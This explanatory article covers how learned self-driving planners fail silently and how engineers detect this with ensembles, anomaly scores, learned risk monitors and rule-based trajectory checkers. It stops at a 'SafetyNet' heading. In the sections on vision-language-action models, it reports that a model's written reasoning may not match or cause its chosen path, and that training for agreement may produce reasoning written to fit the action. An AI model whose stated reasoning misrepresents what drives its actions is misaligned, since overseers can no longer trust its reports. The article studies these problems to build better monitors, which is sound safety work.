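# When a self-driving car's learned planner cannot proceed: detecting the failure, handing over control and stopping safely

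## What a disengagement is, and what changes when the driver is a learned model

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a trip. The software uses data from cameras, and on many cars also from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), to plan a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Engineers used to write most of the planning code by hand. A growing number of companies now use a learned planner, a neural network trained on driving data that outputs the path the car should follow next. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, sells taxi rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Wayve, a London company, began carrying Uber passengers in September 2026 with a human in the driver's seat.

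No self-driving system can drive everywhere. Each is designed for a set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. A car can leave that domain halfway through a trip, for example when a clear motorway turns into a construction zone where a worker directs traffic by hand. It can also get into trouble inside the domain, because a sensor breaks or the planner misreads an ordinary-looking street. Engineers call it a disengagement when automated control ends before the trip is done. The fallback is the human or machine that controls the car after normal automated driving ends.

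### Four events that share a name

People use the word "disengagement" for events that have little in common. In the simplest kind, a person in the driver's seat takes the wheel. They may do this without any alarm, because they dislike what the car is doing. Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026) reports that the driver in Wayve's cars monitors each journey and can take control or brake.

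A takeover request (a "transition demand" in United Nations rules) comes from the system and prompts a person in the car to resume driving. Somebody or something has to keep the car under control until that person responds.

On a car with no driver, the request may go to a human somewhere else. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

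The agent in Austin gave remote assistance, which is information or advice from a distant human to a car that continues to drive itself, so strictly speaking, automated control never ended. In remote driving, the distant human directly controls steering and speed. Remote driving carries different risks, and it is the only one of the two services that makes the human the fallback.

Lastly, the system may stop the car by itself. It does this through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state chosen to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. Stopping in the lane might qualify in some places but be a poor choice in others. A count of disengagements that doesn't separate a nervous test driver taking over from a car stopping in a junction is of little use for judging either.

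### Who must act when the system gives up

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here because they differ in who has to act. At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat must watch the road at all times and be ready to act without a prompt. At Level 3, that person may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to act, and the system itself should manage failures and perform a safe stop, according to an NTSB note to the Austin case.

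A level describes how driving duties are divided between the human and the system, not how well the software drives. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Wayve's London cars have a driver for a legal reason. They run under private-hire licences, which require a human, and nobody is yet using the permit route for driverless taxis that Britain created in May 2026. The same network could in principle drive under any of the three arrangements. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a slide deck by Wayve's vice-president for product and delivery, advertises a system that scales from "L2+" to Level 4. The fallback has to change between those levels, because a Level 2 product can rely on an attentive human, while a Level 4 product must complete the fallback itself.

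### Why a learned planner does not report that it is stuck

The older way to build driving software is the modular stack. One module detects objects, another locates the car, another predicts what other road users will do, and a planner uses their outputs to choose a path. Engineers specify what each module passes to the next, so they can also specify what it passes on when it fails. For example, a positioning module can report that it has lost the car's position, and a planner that searches for a collision-free path can report that it found none. Engineers can then program a response to each type of failure report in advance.

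That advantage is limited because a modular stack reports only the faults that someone has defined. Modular stacks therefore also have silent failures, which are errors that raise no alarm anywhere in the system. For example, a detector that misses a cyclist reports nothing.

An end-to-end stack is driving software trained as a whole, from sensor input to planned path. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such systems as "fully differentiable programs" that turn raw sensor data into a plan or control actions. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final path back through every stage of the network and adjust all the stages together. The stages pass each other learned features, which are long lists of numbers, whereas the stages of a modular stack pass boxes around cars and predicted paths. The network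 outputs a trajectory on every cycle, even when the scene resembles nothing in the training data, because no step in the calculation stops for an unfamiliar scene. Ordinary diagnostics can report a dead camera or an overheated computer, but they don't report when the hardware is working and the path is still a guess.

The reason lies in how engineers train these networks. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to copy an expert driver. Training looks for the network weights θ that minimise

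$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\;\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)$$

Here s is a recorded situation, a is what the expert did in it, π_θ(s) is what the network would do, and ℓ measures the distance between the two. The formula averages this distance over the recordings. No term rewards the network for abstaining, and the recordings contain almost nothing that would teach it to abstain. The human drivers either got through the scene or stopped for a while, and a recording of a confused driver who has stopped looks much like one of a driver waiting at a red light. For the same reason, a planned path of zero length can't replace an alarm. It may mean that the car should wait four seconds or that it will never get out without help.

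Other training methods also lack a built-in signal that the planner cannot proceed. In one family that Chen and colleagues describe, the system learns a cost for each possible trajectory, samples a set of candidates and picks the one with the lowest cost, even when every candidate would hit a wall. Engineers can treat a lowest cost above some limit as "no acceptable path", but then they have added the missing signal by hand and must justify the limit they chose. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward, typically uses simple goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions. Asking for help increases the reward only if the designers assign it a value.

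Two known weaknesses of behaviour cloning make this lack of warning more serious. First, training treats each recorded situation as an independent sample from one fixed distribution, but on the road the car's earlier choices affect which situations it meets next. Small errors can therefore lead it into situations unlike any in the expert's recordings, a problem called covariate shift. Second, the network can rely on a false correlation between part of its input and the right action, which is called causal confusion. For example, it might learn to stay still because the car was still a moment ago. A path based on such a correlation has the same format as a sound one.

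Engineers therefore have to build in a way to detect that the planner cannot proceed. They can train the network to signal this as an extra output, infer it from measurements inside the network, or add a monitor, a component that checks, while the car drives, whether the planner or its plan can be trusted.

### Three designs, and what each leaves open to inspection

How hard that is depends on what the planner exposes. The simplest design is a network that maps sensor input directly to a path. It is also the oldest. Chen and colleagues trace it to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a simple neural network took input from a camera and a laser range finder and output steering. An engineer can inspect the network's inputs, outputs and the activations in between, but nobody has assigned those activations a meaning. If the path swerves, the engineer cannot tell from the record whether the network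 mistook a shadow for a child or something else caused the swerve.

A second design keeps end-to-end training and adds readable intermediate outputs. Chen and colleagues stress that an end-to-end system need not be one black box, and that several leading research systems have separate modules that are optimised together. Waymo takes a similar approach. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned features, with training signals passing through the whole model. The model also outputs an explicit description of objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout. Software on the car can then check a proposed path against the listed objects, but it cannot reject a path because of an object missing from the list. The planner also receives the unlabelled features, so its path may depend on something that never appears in the list.

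The newest design is the vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning. Nvidia has released one for researchers, Alpamayo 1, which Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* describes as a 10-billion-parameter network that reasons from video and shows its logic. Waymo has a related research model, EMMA, which Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents as a version of Google's Gemini that takes in camera images and text and outputs future waypoints. Written reasoning is the easiest of all these outputs for a person to read, and a sentence such as "the road ahead is closed" would be close to the missing report. But the same network produces the text, which may be wrong about the scene or may be a plausible account of a path the network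 chose for other reasons.

Speed is a further obstacle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone. Waymo runs one alongside a faster system that fuses the sensor data. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, for example, the lanes may be physically clear, but the vision-language model contributes a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. This signal means something like "do not proceed", and it comes from a learned component that Waymo had to add to the faster driving system.

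### How far the companies call their systems end-to-end

Waymo rejects pure end-to-end systems. It wrote in August 2026 that networks that go straight from pixels to steering commands "run the risk of black box failures". Its own cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws (Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" too). Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. By the survey's broader definition, however, a model with training signals running all the way through comes close to counting as end-to-end, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. Neither of Waymo's two posts describes what the car does after the validation layer rejects a path.

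Tesla is at the other end. Its account comes mostly from Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, who described the method in a post on X on 25 October 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as saying that "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports a talk in which he conceded that Tesla used to prefer explicit modules "because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla has since built tools to make the network interpretable and testable, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, according to Teslarati.

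Wayve (2026) describes its technology without reservation as "based on end-to-end AI". Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, speaks of replacing the old stack with one network in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He accepts that more data will not eliminate hallucinations and that the architecture itself must be "safe by design". He is sceptical of adding a rule-based stack to a learned one, which in his view often gets "the worst of both worlds". It is less clear how Wayve's cars would stop without a driver. An undated job advert, Wayve's *Software Engineer, Safety*, lists designing and implementing minimum risk manoeuvres among the duties, which suggests that the company treats stopping as a separate engineering task. The advert does not show whether rules or a network would carry out the manoeuvres.

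NVIDIA has chosen the hybrid that Kendall distrusts. Its Level 2 software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end stack for the core driving with a parallel "classical safety stack". In a later description of the same car, NVIDIA claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution.

All of these people have a commercial interest in what they say. Axios observes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour the company with the longest record, and Kendall's argument against hybrids promotes his own product. Their descriptions are good evidence of what each company has built, but not of which design fails more safely.

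They also limit what anyone can learn from incidents. Waymo's cars have no driver to cover for them, so when a fallback goes wrong, it happens in public and investigators document it. Those records are useful on remote advice, stopping places and stranded cars, but much less useful on how a learned planner signals trouble. In Austin, something in the car flagged uncertainty about the bus, but the NTSB account does not identify the component. It could have been a readable output, the language model or a hand-written rule. In the systems closest to pure end-to-end, such as a Wayve taxi in London or a Tesla that its owner supervises, a person in the seat can step in before any alarm would have sounded, and then nobody finds out whether the system would have detected the problem itself.

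### From the first sign of trouble to a moving car

Responding to a planner that cannot proceed takes five steps. The first is to detect the problem early enough to leave some lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the moment at which harm can no longer be avoided. The second is to decide whether the alarm justifies giving up normal driving, since a car that stops at every doubtful reading is also a hazard. The third is to choose a fallback: the person in the driver's seat, a remote human or another piece of software. In the fourth step, the fallback manoeuvres the car to a minimal risk condition, perhaps through the same scene that the planner could not handle. The fifth is recovery, in which the car moves off again or somebody fetches it.

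A failure detector detects the problem and supplies evidence for the decision. The argument that the fallback is the harder design problem rests on the remaining steps, because each needs a competent driver just when the usual one has proved unreliable. Waabi, which develops driverless vehicles, commits in a safety self-assessment to reaching a minimal risk condition after "any single independent fault". This promise is demanding but clear when a part breaks. However, a learned planner can misjudge a scene while every part is working, and that error may never register as a fault. In that case, even an excellent fallback would not be activated.

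## Reading a warning from inside the learned planner

A learned planner outputs a path whether or not the path is good, but engineers can use other numbers from the same calculation as warning signs. They can run several networks on the same scene and compare the results, measure how unusual the camera image is, or train another network to predict when the planner will go wrong. If the planner also writes out its reasoning, they can check whether the text matches the path. Each method measures something that tends to accompany danger rather than danger itself, and most false alarms and silent failures occur when one is present without the other.

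### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same job, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. The networks give similar outputs in scenes that resemble the training data because they have all fitted the same examples. In other scenes, the training data does not determine the output, so the networks extrapolate differently. Their disagreement is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

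Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner around this idea. Each of K networks takes a scene x and a candidate path y, and outputs q_k(y|x), which is the likelihood that an expert driver would take that path there. The disagreement about the path is the variance of the logarithms of these likelihoods:

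$$u(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\log q_k(y\mid x)-m(y)\right)^2,\qquad m(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

Suppose three networks, A, B and C, score three paths: carrying straight on, steering round and braking. They do this for a familiar scene, where cars are queuing at a red light, and an unfamiliar one, where a fallen tree blocks half the lane. The scores below are invented log-likelihoods, and a score closer to zero means the path looks more like expert driving.

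| Path | Red light: A, B, C | Disagreement | Fallen tree: A, B, C | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry straight on | −9, −10, −9 | 0.2 | −1, −9, −8 | 12.7 |
| Steer round | −8, −8, −7 | 0.2 | −10, −1, −7 | 14.0 |
| Brake | −2, −2, −3 | 0.2 | −4, −5, −3 | 0.7 |

At the red light, all three networks give braking the best score, and their disagreement is 0.2 for every path. At the tree, network A would go straight on and network B would steer round it, and the disagreement about those two paths is more than fifty times as high. An alarm limit of 5 would separate the two scenes if the car were about to follow network A.

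However, the formula scores a single path rather than the whole scene. The three networks give braking at the tree similar, mediocre ratings, so a monitor that scored only the braking path would register a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 and might not issue a warning.

Filos and colleagues also used the ensemble to choose the path. Their worst-case version gives each path the lowest score that any network assigns to it, then picks the path whose lowest score is best:

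$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\;\min_{k}\;\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

At the tree, the lowest scores are −9, −10 and −5, so the car brakes. With network A or B alone, it would have driven on. The formula returns a path even when every candidate is terrible, so it does not replace an alarm. In a variant of the method, the car requests guidance from an expert driver when the uncertainty is too great for any path to look safe.

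On recorded drives in Boston, Filos and colleagues found that the worst-case version's planned path was on average 3.29 metres from the human driver's, against 3.64 metres for a similar planner with one network. That test is open-loop, meaning the planned path never moves the car, so it cannot show whether the car would have recovered from a mistake. They also built a simulated benchmark of novel scenes, on which their methods beat every baseline. They claim only that the method can detect and recover from "some distribution shifts".

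An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation, both in training and in every planning cycle, unless the networks share parts. Dropout sampling avoids the extra training. Engineers train one network, then run it several times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time. They use the spread of the resulting paths as the measure of disagreement. The repeated runs still add computation to every planning cycle. Engineers can reduce this by repeating only the planner's last stage, but then every run relies on the same interpretation of the scene.

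Both methods have done poorly in later tests on larger planners. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried them on UniAD, a research planner that detects and tracks road users, predicts their movement and then plans a path, with all stages trained together. They evaluated each signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 50%. Dropout sampling in UniAD's planning stage reached 64% on recorded drives and 50% in simulated emergencies. An ensemble of five did no better. The variance in its paths' endpoints reached 60% for UniAD and 63% for VAD, another research planner.

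These results don't directly refute the 2020 method, which measures the spread of likelihoods and was designed to detect unfamiliar scenes. Xiong and colleagues measured the spread of the paths' endpoints and tested for collisions. But a car needs the warning to avoid harm, and the generic measures of uncertainty were close to useless for warning of collisions.

### Why networks trained alike can agree and be wrong

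Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ from one network to the next. Suppose K networks estimate a quantity with true value t, such as the distance to a stopped bus. Call the estimates f_k and their average f̄. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k-t)^2=(\bar f-t)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the networks. The last term is their disagreement, which software can compute on the road. The term before it is their shared error, which nobody can compute without knowing the true distance. If the bus is 20 metres away and three networks put it at 60, 61 and 62 metres, their disagreement is 0.7 and their shared error is 1,681. Because the disagreement is so small, the alarm stays off even though all three planned paths would hit the bus.

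Ordinary training gives the networks many errors in common, because they usually have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings with the same loss. Random starting weights lead them to different solutions, but a false correlation that helps one network fit the data helps all of them. If nearly every stationary vehicle in the night-time recordings had its lights on, all the networks might learn to overlook an unlit one. Adding more networks of the same kind would then make the ensemble need more computation without making it more likely to give a warning.

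The five networks in the UniAD ensemble had even more in common, because Xiong and colleagues froze the released planner's image processing, tracking and mapping stages and retrained only the later stages from new random weights. If the shared tracker misses a bus, none of the five planning stages receives it as a tracked object. The networks in the VAD ensemble also shared their predictions of how other road users would move.

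This sharing probably explains part of the weak result, but the experiment cannot show how much. Endpoints can also vary harmlessly, because a plan that stops two metres earlier may be just as safe. The same five UniAD networks gave a much better warning when the researchers counted how many of them planned a path that overlapped with a road user's predicted position. That count reached an AUROC of 82% (70% on VAD). Five complete planners trained separately might share fewer errors, although they would still share the gaps in their training data.

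### How unusual the scene looks

An out-of-distribution score measures how far a scene is from the training data, regardless of the planner's output. Stocco and colleagues presented a well-known example, SelfOracle, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020). It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Because the autoencoder trains only on images of normal driving, it rebuilds normal scenes well and strange ones badly. The difference between the original and rebuilt images is the warning score.

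This method takes little compute because it runs a separate network only once, and it needs no access to the planner. It should respond to thick fog or a smeared lens. However, it cannot recognise a dangerous arrangement of ordinary things, such as a child stepping out between two parked cars. It may also flag a bright mural that the planner would have driven past without trouble.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested SelfOracle on Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to the vision-language-action model that Nvidia released for researchers. They trained two kinds of autoencoder on about 126,000 simulated images of normal driving. They ran both on 100 planned paths that they had already judged by hand, nine of them unsafe. The simpler autoencoder flagged three of the nine unsafe paths and 16 of the 91 safe ones. The other flagged none of the unsafe paths and three of the safe ones.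 In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the simpler autoencoder flagged one and the other flagged two.

The numbers are small, and the researchers had to adapt SelfOracle to a simulator it was not built for. But the simulator also made detection somewhat easier, because its images become distorted when the car leaves the recorded route. This distortion raises SelfOracle's score and would not occur on a real road. Even so, SelfOracle missed most of the unsafe plans.

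A newer approach measures how unusual a scene is from the planner's internal features instead of from pixels. Engineers store the features of many training scenes and measure how far a new scene's features are from them. Differences that the planner ignores, such as the colour of a house, should then matter less. But when Xiong and colleagues plotted UniAD's internal features, the points clustered by individual drive, and drives that the planner had not trained on often fell in different places from the training drives. A distance score might therefore treat an ordinary new street as unusual.

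### Training another network to predict failure

Engineers can collect examples of failure and train a network to recognise them, rather than rely on disagreement or strangeness to coincide with failure. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) did this in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, using about 150,000 recorded sequences from Swiss roads. They divided the recordings into three equal parts and used one to train a network that outputs steering angle and speed from camera video.

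They then ran this driving network on another part of the recordings and compared it with the human driver. If its steering or speed differed from the human's by more than a set limit, they marked that moment as a failure. A predictor network learned from these marks to label the next two seconds "Safe" or "Hazardous". They kept the remaining part for testing. The predictor needed recordings that the driving network had not trained on, because the driving network does unrealistically well on its training data and would have failed too rarely there for the predictor to learn from.

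On the road, such a predictor requires one more network run. It can detect conditions in which the planner has often gone wrong before, such as heavy traffic or glare, but it has no examples of new kinds of failure. The label is a poor measure of danger, because a planner that brakes slightly earlier than the human counts as failing if the difference is above the limit, while one that copies a careless human counts as safe. This predictor looks at most two seconds ahead, so it can't give more warning than that.

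A year later, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) proposed a predictor that uses a saliency map from inside the driving network. The map is an image that marks which parts of the camera view most affected the steering, and a student network learns to estimate the steering error from it. The results were preliminary, but later research also used information from inside the driving network.

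### How RiskMonitor works

RiskMonitor, described by Xiong and colleagues, is also a learned predictor, but it uses a different label and input. Training penalises planners such as UniAD when a planned path comes too close to another road user. The researchers freeze the weights of a trained planner, run it on recorded drives and calculate whether the penalty for each planned path is above zero. In their set-up, this means that the path comes within about a metre of where another road user actually went. RiskMonitor learns to predict whether a path has a penalty above zero, as 7% to 8% of them do.

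RiskMonitor takes tokens as input, which are the lists of numbers that one stage of the planner passes to the next. The planner computes its own path from the planning token, and predicts how each nearby road user will move from that road user's motion token. RiskMonitor compares the planning token with all the motion tokens, gives more weight to the road users that matter for the planned path, and outputs the probability of a collision within the next three seconds. The planner still runs once per cycle and needs no retraining.

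The revised version of the paper describes two forms of the monitor. RiskMonitor-T uses tokens alone. RiskMonitor-G also receives explicit geometry, such as the predicted position of each road user relative to the planned path. The researchers compared them with five kinds of baseline:

- a hand-written rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps with the most likely predicted position of any road user
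- a probabilistic version of that rule, which considers all the predicted positions
- dropout sampling
- an ensemble of five planners
- a small network that reads only the planning token

On recorded drives with four different planners, RiskMonitor-G reached an AUROC of 90% to 91%. At the setting where it found half of UniAD's collisions, 63% of its alarms were correct. It ranked collisions better than the hand-written rule did on all four planners.

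The tokens alone did less well. RiskMonitor-T was not significantly different from the hand-written rule on any planner in average precision, which measures how many alarms are correct across all settings. In the first version of the paper, the rule did little better than chance. For the revision, the researchers checked how each planner encodes positions and confirmed their reading against the recorded data, and the rule then performed much better. The planner's hidden features do contain a warning, but much of it is also available in the positions the planner outputs.

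False alarms are a serious problem for all these monitors. RiskMonitor-G detects 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan leads towards a collision if engineers accept one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% if they accept one every 30 seconds. Passengers in a taxi would not tolerate either rate of false alarms. The researchers had only 50 minutes of driving for this test, too little to measure detection at a tolerable rate such as one false alarm an hour, and they say the results do not show that the monitor is ready for use.

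The monitor can also miss collisions with objects that the planner has not detected. Such objects were involved in between 11% and 21% of the collisions. With the threshold set so that 10% of harmless plans trigger an alarm, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones. UniAD passes only tracked objects to its later stages, so the monitor receives no geometry for a bus that the tracker has missed. On another planner, SparseDrive, the monitor caught collisions with undetected objects about as often as those with detected ones. How well a monitor catches these collisions therefore depends on what information the planner passes to it.

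### What the 66.5% measures

The abstract of the first version reports that RiskMonitor "improves collision avoidance ability by 66.5%". This is the relative reduction in crash rate in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves, so the planner's driving affects the images it receives next. The first version reports that UniAD crashed in 68.7% of runs on average when it used its built-in collision optimisation, and in 23.0% when RiskMonitor could also trigger the brakes.

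The revised version reports new results from repeating the experiment with 1,000 runs for each arrangement. At the first alarm, the car starts braking at no more than 6 metres per second squared until it stops, and it stays stopped until the run ends. With RiskMonitor-G, the collision rate falls from 63.9% to 23.7%, a relative reduction of 62.9%.

| Collision rate in the simulator (%) | UniAD alone | With hand-written rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
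|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary road user ahead | 36.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Road user approaching head-on | 85.2 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| Road user approaching from the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| Average of the three | 63.9 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 23.7 |

Every run in this simulator contains a threat of collision, so a monitor that braked in every run would not be penalized for braking unnecessarily. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how many crashes the monitor would prevent in traffic, where most drives contain no threat and a sudden stop may cause a rear-end crash. The hand-written rule alone also achieves a large part of the reduction.

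Even with RiskMonitor-T, the better monitor for head-on runs, the car still crashes in 43.6% of them. Some of the alarms may come too late. But the value of a warning also depends on the manoeuvre it triggers. Braking to a standstill leaves the car in the path of whatever is coming towards it, so even an early alarm would not help much. The results do not separate these two causes.

### Comparing the path with the written reasoning

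Vision-language-action models give engineers more readable output to check. At each planning step, Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short explanation, such as a decision to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead, and outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues treat the explanation as a specification and check whether the path follows it. For example, if the explanation describes a lane change but the path turns into the kerb, software can detect the mismatch without knowing the right action.

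An explanation has to be sound before it can serve as a standard. The researchers examined 150 pairs of explanation and path from simulated drives by hand and judged 50 of the explanations unreliable. In 43 of those, the text relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. The explanations were more reliable for routine driving than for harder decisions, with 61 of 75 judged reliable for lane keeping but only 16 of 42 for lane changes.

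Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not match the stated manoeuvre. To find such cases automatically, the researchers gave the text and the path to a judge, usually a large language model, which scored how well the two matched. Raw coordinates misled the judge. In one scene, the text described a small move to the left to avoid a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent to the right. Relative to the middle of the lane, the car moved about a metre and a half to the left.

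Their best monitor therefore uses a detailed map to calculate the car's position relative to its lane, and also gives this to the judge. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. With raw coordinates, the same judge found 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. A third monitor, which uses fixed phrases and no language model, found nine.

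Accurate checking is slow. Alpamayo can produce a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open-weight judge, typically took 3.75 seconds to check one plan. A car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres in that time. A small language model that ran locally took 30 seconds. Only Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text, came close to keeping up. It took about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. Yu and colleagues give no response time for Opus 5.5. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since successive plans overlap, but nobody has yet established how often checks are needed.

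### What a match does not show

A mismatch between a planned path and its explanation is a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. But five of the 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes matched their explanations, so a perfect consistency monitor would have missed a third of them.

A path can match its explanation and still be dangerous if both rest on the same mistake. In one of the 150 pairs, the model proposed moving left to overtake while another car was coming the other way, so following the explanation faithfully would have risked a head-on collision. The researchers removed explanations like this by hand before they tested the monitors, and a third of the explanations in their sample failed that inspection. A car on the road would have no such filter. The researchers chose the pairs for variety, so that share is a poor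 guide to ordinary driving, and one person labelled most of the pairs alone.

A match also doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the action, because the network may have chosen the path for other reasons. To find out, researchers have to change the sentence, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes. According to Yu and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues ran tests like this in *VLADriveBench* (2026) and found that the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 influenced its actions, while that of ORION, another driving model, had no effect on its actions.

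Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor input of an earlier Alpamayo model, and the path moved 5.3 times as far when the written reasoning changed as when it stayed the same. The reasoning may influence the path, but a disturbance large enough to change what the network detects could also alter each separately. Even if the written reasoning does affect the path, it may leave out the factor that mattered most.

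Training can weaken the check further. Nvidia rewarded an earlier Alpamayo model for agreement between its reasoning and its actions. A network can earn that reward either by choosing a path that follows from its reasoning or by writing reasoning to fit the path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter and colleagues had people evaluate Alpamayo models before and after such reinforcement learning. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Developers who train for agreement should therefore expect it more often, but treat it as weaker evidence that the path follows from the reasoning.

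Much of the other work from 2026 on detecting failures in vision-language-action models concerns robot arms. VLA-FAIL, by Seligmann and colleagues, checks for unusual internal features and for successive actions that contradict each other. *Progress Probes*, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, uses the network's internal activations to estimate how far the robot has got with its task. In a car, such an estimate might distinguish being stuck from waiting, which a planned path of zero length cannot do. But a robot arm that stops making progress has usually failed, whereas a car may be correctly waiting for two minutes at a level crossing.

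## Checking the plan with a separate system

Separate software can check a planned trajectory without access to the network that produced it, and the trajectory is easier to judge than the network's internal values. Engineers can write the checker's rules by hand, read them and test them one at a time, which they cannot do with the learned planner.

The approach is older than learned planners. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture of 1998. Simplex paired a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that took over when the system came close to breaking a safety condition.

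### What a checker calculates

The easiest test is whether the car can physically follow the trajectory. Software uses the trajectory's points and times to calculate the acceleration and steering required, then compares them with the car's limits. For example, taking a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) requires a sideways acceleration of 15²/20, or about 11 metres per second squared. Ordinary road tyres can't provide that even on dry asphalt, so the checker rejects the trajectory.

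For the collision test, the checker places a car-sized rectangle at each planned point and looks for overlaps with rectangles placed where it expects other road users to be at that moment. This requires a list of those road users and a forecast of their movements, and a mistake in either can make the result wrong. The legality test compares the path with traffic lights, stop signs, priority rules and the edge of the drivable surface. It needs an up-to-date description of the road, which an old map may not provide.

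A trajectory that passes goes to the car's controls unchanged. If a trajectory fails, the checker can edit it, for example by keeping the path and lowering the speed, or replace it entirely.

### A formula for following distance

A collision test also needs a limit for how close is too close. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, derives the limit from a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then starts to brake. The smallest safe gap is

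$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of half a second, during which it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the front car brakes at 8 or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 metres during the response time, plus 0.25 from accelerating, and then needs 55.1 metres to stop from its new speed of 21 metres per second. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the smallest safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25,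 or about 40 metres.

If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 22 metres. The formula is exact, but engineers have to choose its inputs. Cautious inputs lead to long gaps that other drivers will fill, while the guarantee fails on a wet road if the inputs are too optimistic. Engineers must make similar choices for the model's rules on sideways distance, right of way and blocked views.

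### SafetyNet

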